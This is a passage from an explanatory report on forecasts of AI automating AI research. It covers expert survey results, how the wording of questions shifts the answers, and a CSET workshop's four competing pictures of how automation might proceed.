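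In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Some of the researchers rated an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of this group gave the argument roughly even odds or better of being broadly correct.

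That is surprisingly high support for an idea that many people regard as fringe, but the question assumes that AI is already doing nearly all the research. Answers about when that might happen depend heavily on the wording. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. A difference of 69 years between such similar questions suggests that most respondents had no worked-out forecast to report. The survey is also older than nearly all the evidence in this section.

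Individual experts' views of what AI can do have gone out of date even faster. Ege Erdil, whose company builds training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer around the time of GPT-5's launch that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks autonomously. Within about a year, that was clearly no longer true. His other objection, that automating research would achieve little without more computing power, has held up much better. It concerned what research requires, and no new model has shown it to be wrong.

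### Why more data may not settle it

Toner and colleagues reported on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. Participants agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but not on how likely it was. They often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

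- In the explosion picture, AI does a growing share of the research, and its improvements remove each bottleneck soon after it appears.
- In the fizzle picture, AI does a growing share as well, but the returns are too low to drive further gains and capabilities level off.
- In the Amdahl's law picture, some tasks never become automatic and people set the pace.
- In the expanding pie picture, progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

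Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% is roughly what people who hold any of the four views would expect in the early stages. They can also explain away a surprise. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools that developers will soon fix. Successes can be explained away too, since the tasks that AI has taken over may have been unusually easy to specify and check.

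Some measurements would still distinguish between the four. If people at AI companies keep moving into kinds of work that did not exist a year earlier, that would be evidence for the expanding pie. A list of tasks from a single month, like Anthropic's, cannot show this unless the company makes a new list each time. Toner and colleagues also suggest comparing how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people, since a company that trusts AI's judgement will let it use scarce chips. But they warn that evidence about the most demanding work, such as setting the direction of a research programme, may not appear until shortly before AI can do all of it.
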